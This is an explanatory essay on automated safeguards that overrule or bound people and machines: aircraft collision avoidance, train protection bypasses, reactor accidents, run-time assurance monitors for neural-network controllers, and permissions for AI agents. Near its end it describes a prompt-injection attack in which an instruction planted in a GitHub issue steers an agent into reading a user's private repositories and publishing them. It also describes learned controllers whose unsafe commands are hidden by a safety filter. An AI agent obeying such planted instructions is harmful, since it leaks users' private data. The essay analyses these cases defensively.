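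To decide how late Auto GCAS could wait to act, engineers asked pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots generally did so with about 1.5 seconds to spare. Auto GCAS waits until 0.25 to 0.8 seconds remain. An alert pilot who sees the ground will almost always have pulled up by then, so if the system has to act, something is probably wrong with the pilot.

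*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's design priorities in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions ranks last even though it is the system's purpose. The designers accepted that the system would miss some crashes because pilots would switch it off if it interfered with their flying. They aimed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record. The 15 test pilots interviewed trusted the system mainly because it did not give false alarms.

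In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "recover" three times. Auto GCAS started the recovery at about the third call. The student woke up and also pulled back on the stick, and the aircraft leveled off less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

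### Canceling the recovery

Pilots wanted final authority over Auto GCAS, and an early test version gave it to them. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a flight report on tests in 1998, explains that moving the stick the wrong way for 0.3 seconds during a recovery could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The engineers therefore changed the design to block the pilot's roll and yaw inputs, but still let the pilot pull up harder. The pilot could cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force.

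A confused pilot might grab the stick, but is less likely to press a separate switch by accident. The forward push is riskier, since a disoriented pilot could push believing the nose is too high. The version in service also has a pilot override, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, and pilots can turn the whole system off.

Letting the pilot help has proved useful. According to Air Force Magazine, the first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g instead of 5 and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the software would have alone.

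### The record of saves

According to Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure before it entered service. That is a strong result, but a system that failed once in 560 recoveries on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 1,670 without a failure.

In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The count may be years old, because Lockheed Martin gives the same totals in an undated description that refers to 2020 as a future year.

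Counting saves also takes judgment, because nobody can know whether the pilot would have recovered unaided. The F-22 has a simpler version that acts at a preset altitude instead of using a terrain map. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center credits it with three saves, while Lockheed Martin considers only one definite. Still, several cases have involved an unconscious pilot in a steep dive at low altitude, and those are fairly clear saves.

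One risk is that pilots will come to rely on the system. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects it to prevent every crash could fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The number of saves would not measure this effect and might even rise because of it.

### Criteria for who should win

Suppose the automation wants to act and the person resists. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the cost of failing to act if it is, and *F* the cost of acting if it is not. Letting the automation win has the lower expected cost if:

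*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a train collision is 10,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, the train should brake even when the chance of a collision is about one in 10,000. When a false action is as harmful as a missed one, the automation should override the person only if it is more likely than not to be right.

*Which error costs more* appears directly in the formula. *Reversibility* affects *F*, because a needless action does less harm if someone can undo it. *Information* affects *p*, because the person's resistance is evidence, and its strength depends on what the person can see. A train driver cannot calculate a braking distance by eye, so the driver's failure to brake is only weak evidence that it is safe to continue. When a pilot who can see the horizon keeps trimming against MCAS, that is much stronger evidence that the automation is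 wrong.

Time determines whether the person can contribute at all. Airliners carry a system called TCAS that detects other aircraft on a collision course. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes how it recommends a maneuver and leaves the pilot to fly it. Relying on the pilot is reasonable here because the pilot usually has a few seconds to respond, whereas Auto GCAS acts when less than one second remains.

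| System | Time left for the person | Better informed | Can people undo it? | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETCS braking | None by the time it brakes, after two alerts | Computer, on braking distance | Yes, by restarting the train | Failing to brake |
| Reactor trip | Often seconds | Usually the sensors | Yes, but a restart takes time | Failing to trip |
| Auto GCAS | Less than a second | Computer, if its map and position are right | Usually, since control returns quickly | Usually failing to pull up |
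| Original MCAS with a bad vane | Minutes on Lion Air 610 | Pilots | Only until the next command | Pushing the nose down |

MCAS with a faulty angle-of-attack vane meets none of the criteria for overruling the pilots. It would have done much better with a working vane, so whether automation should win can change during a flight. Automation that may overrule people therefore needs a way to detect that its information has gone bad, and should give up that power when it detects this.

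## Safeguards switched off and stop controls left unused

Automatic protection can overrule a train driver only while it can still apply the brakes. On 7 March 2015, the crew of a steam train in Wiltshire, England, disabled its automatic protection to avoid a delay. Within two minutes, the train had passed a red signal and run onto a busy junction.

### A valve behind the driver's seat

The locomotive, Tangmere, dates from 1947 but carried two modern safety systems. A warning system sounds a horn before signals and some speed restrictions, and brakes the train if the driver does not respond in time. A train-stop system brakes the train if it passes a red signal or approaches one too fast.

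*Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), by RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigators, reports that the driver was leaning out of the side window because steam and smoke blocked the view ahead. When a horn sounded for a speed restriction, the driver took 4.1 seconds to acknowledge it, longer than the 2.7 allowed, so the brakes came on. The rules said to stop and call the signaller. Instead, the driver alerted the fireman, who opened a valve behind the driver's seat, and the brakes released.

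The driver wanted to avoid delaying other trains, because a steam train takes a long time to get moving again after a stop. The bypass took one turn of a valve meant to keep the air brakes working when the warning system had failed or another locomotive was hauling Tangmere. Neither man fully understood that turning it blocked the brake commands from both safety systems, and the horn and lights kept working as normal.

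The bypass also distracted the driver. While the crew dealt with the brakes, the train passed the yellow signal that warned of the red one ahead. The driver missed it and mistook its horn for part of the earlier warning. About 350 meters before the red signal, the train was traveling at 53 mph, above the train-stop system's limit of 45 mph. The system commanded the brakes, but they did not respond. The driver then saw the red signal and braked, but the train stopped about 550 meters beyond it, or almost 700 meters according to the rail regulator, ORR (2016). Nobody was hurt, but a passenger train had gone through the junction 44 seconds before Tangmere passed the signal.

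RAIB calculates that, with the protection working, the train would still have overrun the signal by about 420 meters. But it would have stopped short of the passenger train's track, so the two could not have collided.

Two checks should have revealed earlier that crews were bypassing the brakes. Staff were supposed to seal the valve so that a broken seal would show that someone had opened it, but they did not record the seals' numbers, and the driver said the valve was never sealed. The data recorder's channel for the valve had not worked for at least ten months. Using other channels, RAIB found that crews had bypassed the brakes on two of the three earlier days for which it had data. Those three days may not be typical, but witnesses also described the practice, and RAIB concluded that some crews had almost certainly come to accept it.

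The crews had a real grievance. Tangmere's horn was hard to hear over the cab noise, so the brakes kept coming on when drivers had not heard a warning. A louder horn would have removed much of the temptation to switch the safeguard off.

ORR prosecuted the operator, West Coast Railway Company, for lacking the procedures, training and monitoring to prevent deliberate misuse. In October 2015, seven months after the overrun, another of the company's firemen bypassed a brake command near Doncaster to save time.

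### What the bypasses at Chernobyl did and did not cause

Chernobyl is the best-known case of operators disabling safeguards, though the disabled safeguards probably contributed little to the explosion. On 26 April 1986, staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup diesel generators started. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, they removed the fuses from the emergency cooling pumps and chained the valves shut for the test, apparently because they feared that cold water would damage the hot core. Operators could also bypass automatic shutdowns by connecting wires between accessible terminals, and the plant's procedures sometimes allowed this.

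IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a reassessment by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, goes through the protections one by one:

| Protection | What the operators did | Did the rules allow it? | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Blocked it | Yes, with the chief engineer's approval | None |
| Shutdown when both turbines stop | Blocked it | Yes, the rules required it at low power | Leaving it on might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
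| Shutdown on low water in the steam drums | Did not reset the trip level | No, technically | None, since a lower trip level still worked |
| Minimum reserve of control rods in the core | Went below it | No | Major |

The reserve of control rods mattered because, in this reactor design, more steam in the cooling water could raise the power, which produced more steam. Pulling out nearly all the rods made this effect much stronger and left the rods badly placed for an emergency. Each rod had a graphite section hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

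The emergency shutdown therefore probably helped destroy the reactor. Engineers had discovered the effect at another plant in 1983 but had not corrected it. Rules on bypassing safeguards could not have made up for a stop control that increased the danger.

The operators also had no good way to monitor the limit they broke. A computer about 50 meters from the control desk needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the reserve, and the automatic protection did not use the result. The staff thought the limit was meant to keep power evenly spread and did not know it affected the reactor's stability.

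In 1986 the same advisers accepted the Soviet account, which blamed the operators almost entirely, and wrote that the turbine trip would have saved the reactor. They withdrew that claim in 1992 but still criticized the staff. The emergency cooling stayed off for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power, which was not part of the planned test. When the operators could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping.

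### Turning down the cooling at Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they thought that was safe. Their training had taught them not to let the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, fill with water, and the gauge showed it filling. A relief valve on top of the tank had stuck open, and the falling pressure let water boil elsewhere in the system, which pushed up the level in the tank. The gauge showed that level correctly, but the level was a misleading guide to the state of the reactor.

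A light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. A temperature sensor in the pipe beyond the valve read higher than normal, which could have revealed the leak. According to Surfing Complexity's blog post *Your lying virtual eyes* (2024), the sensor's display was behind the seven-foot instrument panel, and nobody had trained the staff to use it. The crew took more than two hours to close a backup valve, and by then the core was badly short of water.

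The crew reduced the flow with the ordinary controls, so they did not need a bypass. A permit or a padlock would not have changed their minds. A more useful safeguard would have made them confirm that the reactor had enough water, using an independent measurement such as how far the water was below its boiling point.

### Designing a bypass

People need bypasses to test sensors, make repairs and move broken-down trains. If designers don't provide a convenient one, staff will improvise with wires or a spare valve. A well-designed bypass has several features that Tangmere's valve lacked:

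- *Permission.* Someone who does not bear the cost of the delay should agree first. On Tangmere, the person who wanted to keep moving also decided to open the valve. Chernobyl shows the limits of permission, since the chief engineer approved blocking the emergency cooling.
- *A time limit.* The approval should cover the job and then run out. Otherwise a bypass for a short test can last 11 hours.
- *A visible alarm.* Everyone who relies on the safeguard should be able to see that it is off, including people who arrive later. A driver taking over Tangmere would have seen normal indications with the valve open.
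- *Automatic return.* The safeguard should come back on without anyone having to remember it. It should give a warning first, so that it doesn't trip the plant while a technician is still working on a sensor.
- *Reduced operation.* The machine should run more slowly, or at lower power or pressure, until the protection is back.

The European train control override has most of these features, since it works only at low speed and ends by itself after a set time or distance.

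The value of a time limit is easy to calculate. The safety system in the earlier reactor example failed on about 4.4 demands in 1,000. If staff bypass it for a fraction *f* of the year, the chance that it fails to act becomes roughly:

*f* + 0.0044

Bypassing the safeguard for 49 hours a year makes *f*, the fraction of time it is bypassed, about 0.0056. This raises the total probability of failure on demand to 0.01, the worst figure that still counts as SIL 2. A week of bypasses a year raises it to about 0.024, or one failure in 42 demands, compared with one in 230 without bypasses. The real figure is probably worse, because the formula assumes that bypasses and emergencies coincide only by chance. Staff tend to use bypasses during tests, repairs and startups, when trouble is more likely.

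Reduced operation can do even more. Tangmere needed about 770 meters to stop from roughly 53 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 20 mph, an invented limit, it would have needed:

770 × (20 / 53)² ≈ 110 meters

The driver began braking at most 230 meters before the signal. If opening the valve had also limited the train to 20 mph, the driver could have seen the signal and stopped in time. A crew worried about delays would also have had much less reason to open the valve.

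### The escalator at Davis station

An emergency stop that works and has not been tampered with can still fail to prevent harm because nobody presses it. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a 40-year-old man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez writes that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none of them pressed the marked stop button. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

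After a person fell on an MBTA escalator, about 12 people walked past before someone called the emergency number roughly 18 minutes later, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). The escalator's stop button would have stopped the steps at once, whereas a call brings help only after a delay.

People sometimes press these buttons. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that passers-by stopped an escalator in June 2026 after it caught someone's loose clothing, and that the person was unhurt. On 31 July, an escalator at Davis station caught a woman's clothing. The rider ahead of her pressed the button, and the woman was left with a hand injury, according to the local television station WHDH (2026).

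Three incidents are too few to show how often people act, or why. The rider in July was next to the woman when she fell, whereas the people in February found a man already lying there and may have misjudged what was wrong. The February death had also been in the news by July. After the July incident, the transit authority reminded the public that anyone may press the button, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026). Someone who is unsure whether they are allowed to stop a public escalator, or who has never noticed the button, may not press it in time.

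The escalator's stop control was about as simple as one can be, but a dozen people still did not use it. This is a serious problem for any safety case that relies on bystanders to stop a machine. Where the hazard can kill within minutes, the machine needs a sensor that stops it or staff assigned to watch it.

### The go-around that pilots rarely make

Trained professionals also leave stop controls unused. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and climb away (a "go-around") if the approach is "unstable", for example too fast, too steep or out of line with the runway below a set height. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and pilots go around in only about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017).

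Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, used surveys of pilots and airline managers to examine why crews land from unstable approaches instead of going around as the rule requires. Pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic and underestimated the risk of landing anyway. Managers paid little attention to the violations. The industry had come to treat breaking the rule as normal, much as some crews on Tangmere did with the valve. Most unstable approaches end in an uneventful landing, so each one makes the rule seem unnecessary to the crew.

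The pilots have a point, because going around is itself risky. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit. Go-arounds are rare, so pilots get little practice at them. A rule that made all 400 crews go around would expose many of them to this risk when they would have landed safely.

The possible benefit is also uncertain. Blajev and Curtis say that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, that a go-around could have prevented (83%). But excursions are only one kind of landing accident, and the 83% may not hold for the others. Also, just over half of the landing excursions followed a stable approach, so following the approach rule more strictly would not have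 prevented them.

They recommend rewriting the criteria to match the real risk, having managers follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew, and fitting aircraft with automatic alerts. They think the alerts could be the most effective measure, which makes sense because with an alert, pilots don't have to judge their own approach while busy flying it.

### How fast people really respond

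A designer who relies on a person to intervene has to assume how long that person will take. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS command within three seconds. The Indonesian investigators found that the captain of Lion Air 610 pulled back on the control column within that time, but the crew that flew the plane the previous evening took more than three and a half minutes to find the switches that stopped MCAS.

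The two times measure different things. Pulling against an unexpected movement is a reflex, while finding the right switches requires recognizing the fault among several misleading warnings, choosing a procedure and carrying it out. Even a correct assumption about the reflex is therefore of little use in estimating how long the diagnosis takes.

At first the FAA also relied on crews to diagnose the failure. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered them to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer as an interim measure. The Ethiopian crash followed four months later. The FAA then set a stricter aim for the redesign, that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing still revised or added eight procedures, but the software's limits now have to keep the airplane controllable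 while the crew finds the right one.

Drivers' takeover times vary even more than pilots'. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton asked 26 people in a simulated self-driving car at 70 mph to take control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and generally took longer if they had been reading. At that speed, the car covers about 60 meters in the shortest time and 800 in the longest. Some of the slow drivers would surely have reacted faster in an emergency, but a design based on the average would still leave the slowest without enough time.

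Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel without being in control. In a simulator study at the University of Leeds, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over control.

### Strong automation that says little

People respond late partly because the automation gives them little to respond to. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) describes automation that cannot detect whether its model of the world is accurate. Its actions are right for the model but can be disastrous in the real world. Such automation is "strong" because it has a lot of authority and "silent" because it reveals little about what it is doing.

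MCAS and the autopilot at Nagoya each did what would have been right in another situation, moved the stabilizer too far for the elevators to counter, and gave the crew little sign of what it was doing.

Strong automation is hard to correct when it doesn't report what it is doing, because people see only its effects, which usually have several possible causes. By the time they suspect the automation, it may already have made a large change. If they push back without switching it off, it can treat their input as a disturbance and work harder against it, as the Nagoya autopilot did. Weaker automation gives people more time to identify the cause, and they can identify it sooner if the automation reports what it is doing.

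But automation that sounds an alert for everything is not much better, because people stop listening or have the noise removed, as happened with the A300's trim sound. The most useful alerts are for rare events the person needs to know about, such as the automation working against them. An alert that sounded only when the autopilot trimmed against the pilot's push would have been silent on almost every flight. At Nagoya, it could have started early in the 18 seconds the stabilizer took to reach its limit.

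## Bounding AI that controls physical machines

People are often slow to correct strong automation, so engineers sometimes use a second computer to correct it. This is especially useful when the first computer runs a neural network, a program that learns its behavior through training rather than following rules engineers wrote. Neural networks can fly aircraft and steer robots well, but nobody can check what they will do in every situation.

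For ordinary aviation software, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test until every part of the code has run. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains that this fails for learned software because nothing in a neural network's code corresponds to a requirement, and because running all of the code proves little. A typical network does the same arithmetic on every input, so one test can run all of its code. Learned controllers are difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's airworthiness criteria, according to *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023).

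Flight testing cannot show that a neural network is reliable enough for commercial aviation. Hobbs and colleagues note that the industry considers a failure "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident of that rate from testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without a failure, and would have to start again after retraining the network.

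### The Simplex design

In the Simplex design, a form of run-time assurance, a neural network controls the machine, but engineers do not rely on it for safety. A simple monitor checks each command, and a backup controller takes over if the command would put the machine in an unsafe state. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switching mechanism, which are much simpler than the network. Auto GCAS on the F-16 works this way, with a human pilot in place of the network. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

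The backup needs a safe state to aim for. A ground robot can stop, an airplane can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can move to an orbit that keeps its distance from other objects. The switching rule then runs many times a second:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the machine will be one step later if it carries out the command.
3. Starting from that predicted position and speed, the monitor simulates the backup maneuver.
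4. If the backup would still reach a safe state without breaking a limit on the way, the monitor passes the command to the machine.
5. If not, the monitor rejects the command and the backup takes over immediately.

Suppose the machine starts in a condition from which the backup works. The monitor accepts only commands that lead to another such condition, so the backup still works whenever the monitor rejects a command. This holds however the network chooses its commands, so engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again.

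For a simple machine, engineers can calculate all the safe conditions in advance, and the monitor can look them up. For a complicated one, it is easier for the monitor to simulate the backup while the machine runs, but the simulation gets less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

The designer also has to decide when the network gets control back. If this happens as soon as the machine is safe again, the two controllers can alternate rapidly, which wears out brakes and motors. A latch that keeps the backup in control for longer prevents this. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its maneuver until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

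### A robot approaching an obstacle

Suppose a neural network is driving a warehouse robot at 10 meters per second toward a stationary obstacle. The backup can brake at 5 m/s², and 0.2 seconds pass between the decision to brake and the brakes taking hold. The robot needs:

distance during the delay: 10 × 0.2 = 2 m

braking distance: 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m

The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at least 12 meters before the obstacle, because after a later switch even a perfect backup would hit it. Until that point, the monitor does not need to restrict how the network drives.

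The figure of 12 meters is only as good as the assumptions behind it. The table shows what happens if the monitor switches at 12 meters and one of them is wrong:

| What is different | Distance needed | Robot's speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 m | – |
| The network accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 13.3 m | 3.6 m/s |
| The delay is 0.4 seconds | 14 m | 4.5 m/s |
| The obstacle is a person walking toward the robot at 1 m/s | 14.2 m | 3.8 m/s |
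| The floor is slippery and halves the braking | 22 m | 7.1 m/s |

The monitor can handle the first of these errors by checking the proposed command as well as the current speed. Handling the others requires a safety margin or a better measurement. As with limits on an autopilot's authority, the backup must be able to counter the worst the network can do, with a margin.

### A filter that changes commands gradually

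Simplex lets the network do what it wants until the last moment, then brakes hard. A *control-barrier filter* starts earlier and changes the command as little as it can. It solves a small optimization problem at every step:

minimize ‖*u* − *w*‖²

subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · [*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] ≥ −*α* *h*(*x*)

- *x* is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
- *w* is the command the network proposes, and *u* is the command the filter sends. The double bars measure the size of the difference between them.
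- *h*(*x*) is the safety function, which is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside.
- *f*(*x*) is how the state would change with no command, and *g*(*x*) is how much a command changes it.
- ∇*h*(*x*) is how *h* responds to small changes in the state, so the whole left side is the rate at which *h* is changing.
- *α* is a positive number that sets how fast *h* may fall.

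Far from the edge, *h* is large and is allowed to fall quickly, so the filter usually leaves the command unchanged. Near the edge, *h* is allowed to fall only slowly, and at the edge it must not fall at all.

Take a simpler version of the robot that accepts speed commands directly, and ignore the delay. Let *x* be the distance to the obstacle and let *h*(*x*) = *x*. Driving forward at speed *u* shortens the distance at that rate, so *f* = 0, *g* = −1 and the condition becomes:

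−*u* ≥ −*α* *x*, or *u* ≤ *α* *x*

With *α* = 0.5 per second, the filter allows 15 m/s at 30 meters from the obstacle, 10 m/s at 20 meters and 2 m/s at 4 meters. If the network keeps commanding 10 m/s, the filter first intervenes at 20 meters. It initially slows the robot at 0.5 × 10 = 5 m/s², the maximum the brakes can deliver, and then more gently. With *α* = 1, the filter would not intervene until 10 meters, where the robot would have to brake at 10 m/s², twice that maximum. The designer must therefore choose *h* and *α* so that the machine can always carry out at least one permitted command.

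The smoother filter can make a machine circle endlessly, drift away without limit or get stuck, as Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. If a robot's goal is directly behind a pillar, for example, the filter may cancel the forward motion and leave no sideways motion to take the robot around it, so the robot stays safe but never reaches its goal. In their simulations, tuning the controller and the filter together removed some of these traps.

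### Flight tests on the X-62A

The US Air Force has flown neural networks on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified for testing flight software. In a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). These flights led to mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph, and that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the program.

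The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's "safety trip system" with letting teams update a network and fly it again within hours without raising airworthiness problems. Teams could do this because the safeguard was verified separately from the network.

Two safety pilots were also on board. They never had to take control from the AI in the flights before the dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. That is encouraging, but 21 flights are too few to show how the AI would do over thousands. The same article reports that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and that the team added one before flying. Without it, a network could have learned to win with turns that would break a real aircraft.

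A control-barrier method flew on the same aircraft in September 2024, but over a human pilot's commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes a version that blends two commands:

actual command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

The backup was a level 180-degree turn. The computer simulated it continuously and raised *λ* from near 0 toward 1 as the predicted path approached a limit. In five flights, the system completed all 14 test points, including some where the pilot tried to break the limits. In one, it kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet.

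The aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because its real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. It also bounced gently near the altitude limits while the pilot kept pushing toward them. Giving the backup more control would have reduced the bouncing, but the designers wanted the pilot to keep some authority.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a control-barrier filter to constrain a neural network, but only in simulation, on a detailed model of the X-62A. The flight evidence for networks and for these filters therefore comes from separate tests.

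### Results with learned controllers and learned filters

Simplex has also worked on the ground. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer) describes a demonstration in which it kept a taxiing aircraft safe despite defects in the neural network steering it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) reports tests on mobile robots, in which Simplex maintained safety when the researchers injected faults and when the main controller was a network trained to imitate another controller. Their version chooses among several backups according to the situation, because a single cautious backup leaves the network less room to operate.

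Some researchers now train the filter as well as the controller. *FAITH* (2026) reports safety scores of 99.98% and 100% in two test environments for a controller that learned its task with a trained filter in place. These results are strong, but 99.98% still means two failures in 10,000, and a learned filter brings back the original problem of verifying a neural network.

A filter that relies on a learned model of the machine can also fail completely. In simulations for *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a filter protected a small drone's altitude but never enforced the speed limit on two walking and running robots, because the model's error was so large for them that the filter was effectively inactive. The size of the error predicted this failure, so engineers could check the error before relying on the filter.

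A good safety record can also hide a bad controller. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) uses the term "filter masking" for cases where the network keeps proposing unsafe commands but the filter corrects them, so the record shows no violations. If a filter misses one unsafe command in a million, a network that proposes one an hour will get one through every million hours on average, while a network that proposes 1,000 an hour will get one through every 1,000 hours. The paper recommends counting violations before and after filtering, and testing the network with the final safeguard off. That test should be done in a simulator.

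### What the standards require

ASTM, a US standards body, published the first standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft. The first edition followed the Simplex design, and Hobbs and colleagues write that a second edition allowed other filters.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the main document on AI and safety functions more generally. ISO (2024) lists three uses it covers: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Simplex with a conventional monitor is an example of the second use. As a technical report, the document offers guidance but imposes no requirements, as the certification firm Nemko explains in *ISO/IEC TR 5469*. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers the same uses but will include requirements.

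The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) is stricter. It applies to machinery from 20 January 2027, though not to most aircraft, road vehicles or military machines. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy must stay within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

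According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess self-evolving machine learning that performs the safety function itself. A manufacturer that uses AI to control a robot but a conventional monitor to stop the robot would apparently avoid this requirement, which gives companies a reason to choose Simplex.

However, the regulation does not define "self-evolving". The testing firm Intertek (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also systems whose training ends before sale. Most AI in use today does not learn after sale, so the narrow reading would exempt most learned safety functions from compulsory outside assessment.

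In July 2026 the European Union moved the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act, its general law on AI. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may follow standards written for the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

### Where the method stops working

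A monitor protects only against hazards that someone has specified. In some of the Guardrails flights, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The system had no limit to prevent this, and its model did not track changes in airspeed. Limits can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace, one experimental system prioritizes avoiding the ground and may let the aircraft cross the boundary. Engineers can calculate where a moving machine will be in a second, but they have no comparable equation for predicting the consequences of an email or payment sent by a software agent.

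The monitor also needs an accurate position for the machine. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists a filter's requirements: recent measurements with known error bounds, a correction the machine can carry out, and a fallback if the calculation fails. If a machine is moving at 10 m/s, a position reading that is 0.3 seconds old is off by 3 meters. If the network and the monitor use the same camera, both may fail to detect a glass door. A fault in shared power or memory can also disable both at once, so the separation required between control and safety systems in chemical plants matters here too.

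Bad data can make the backup itself dangerous. If Auto GCAS used the wrong orientation for the aircraft, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore monitors the systems it depends on and does not start a recovery if one has failed.

Finally, the safe state has to be reachable. A two-legged robot that loses power mid-stride falls over, so its backup has to keep it balanced until it can stop. If a person steps out from behind a shelf 5 meters ahead of the warehouse robot, the robot hits them at about 8 m/s, even if the monitor reacts perfectly. At 5 m/s, it would need only 3.5 meters to stop. Around blind corners, the monitor therefore has to limit the robot's speed before detecting anyone.

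## Permissions, spending caps and rate limits for AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools or machines. It may be able to delete files or transfer money. A monitor cannot predict the consequences of such actions the way it can predict a robot's stopping distance, so engineers limit which accounts the agent can reach, how much money it can commit and how often it can act.

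### How an agent gets its authority

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs *tools*, functions it can call to do things such as read a file or send a payment. Many tools connect to the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to services. The tool presents a *credential* (a password, key or access token) to the service, which applies that credential's permissions.

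Some agents act with their user's permissions, while others have their own identity, like a new employee's account. A separate identity is easier to restrict and to trace, but someone has to decide what it may do. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a consumer-credit business whose systems had no process for fitting permissions to one agent's job. The agents ended up on general-purpose accounts with far more access than any task required, and reviewers found permissions that nobody could justify.

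*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, where programmers keep code in repositories. A coding assistant needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository. But if the user connects the assistant with an older type of access token that has broad scope, it gets about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of them can make changes.

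Giving an agent more access than its task needs is dangerous because strangers can write issues in a public repository. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs reported that a malicious instruction planted in an issue could steer an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. An access token limited to the public repository would prevent this theft.

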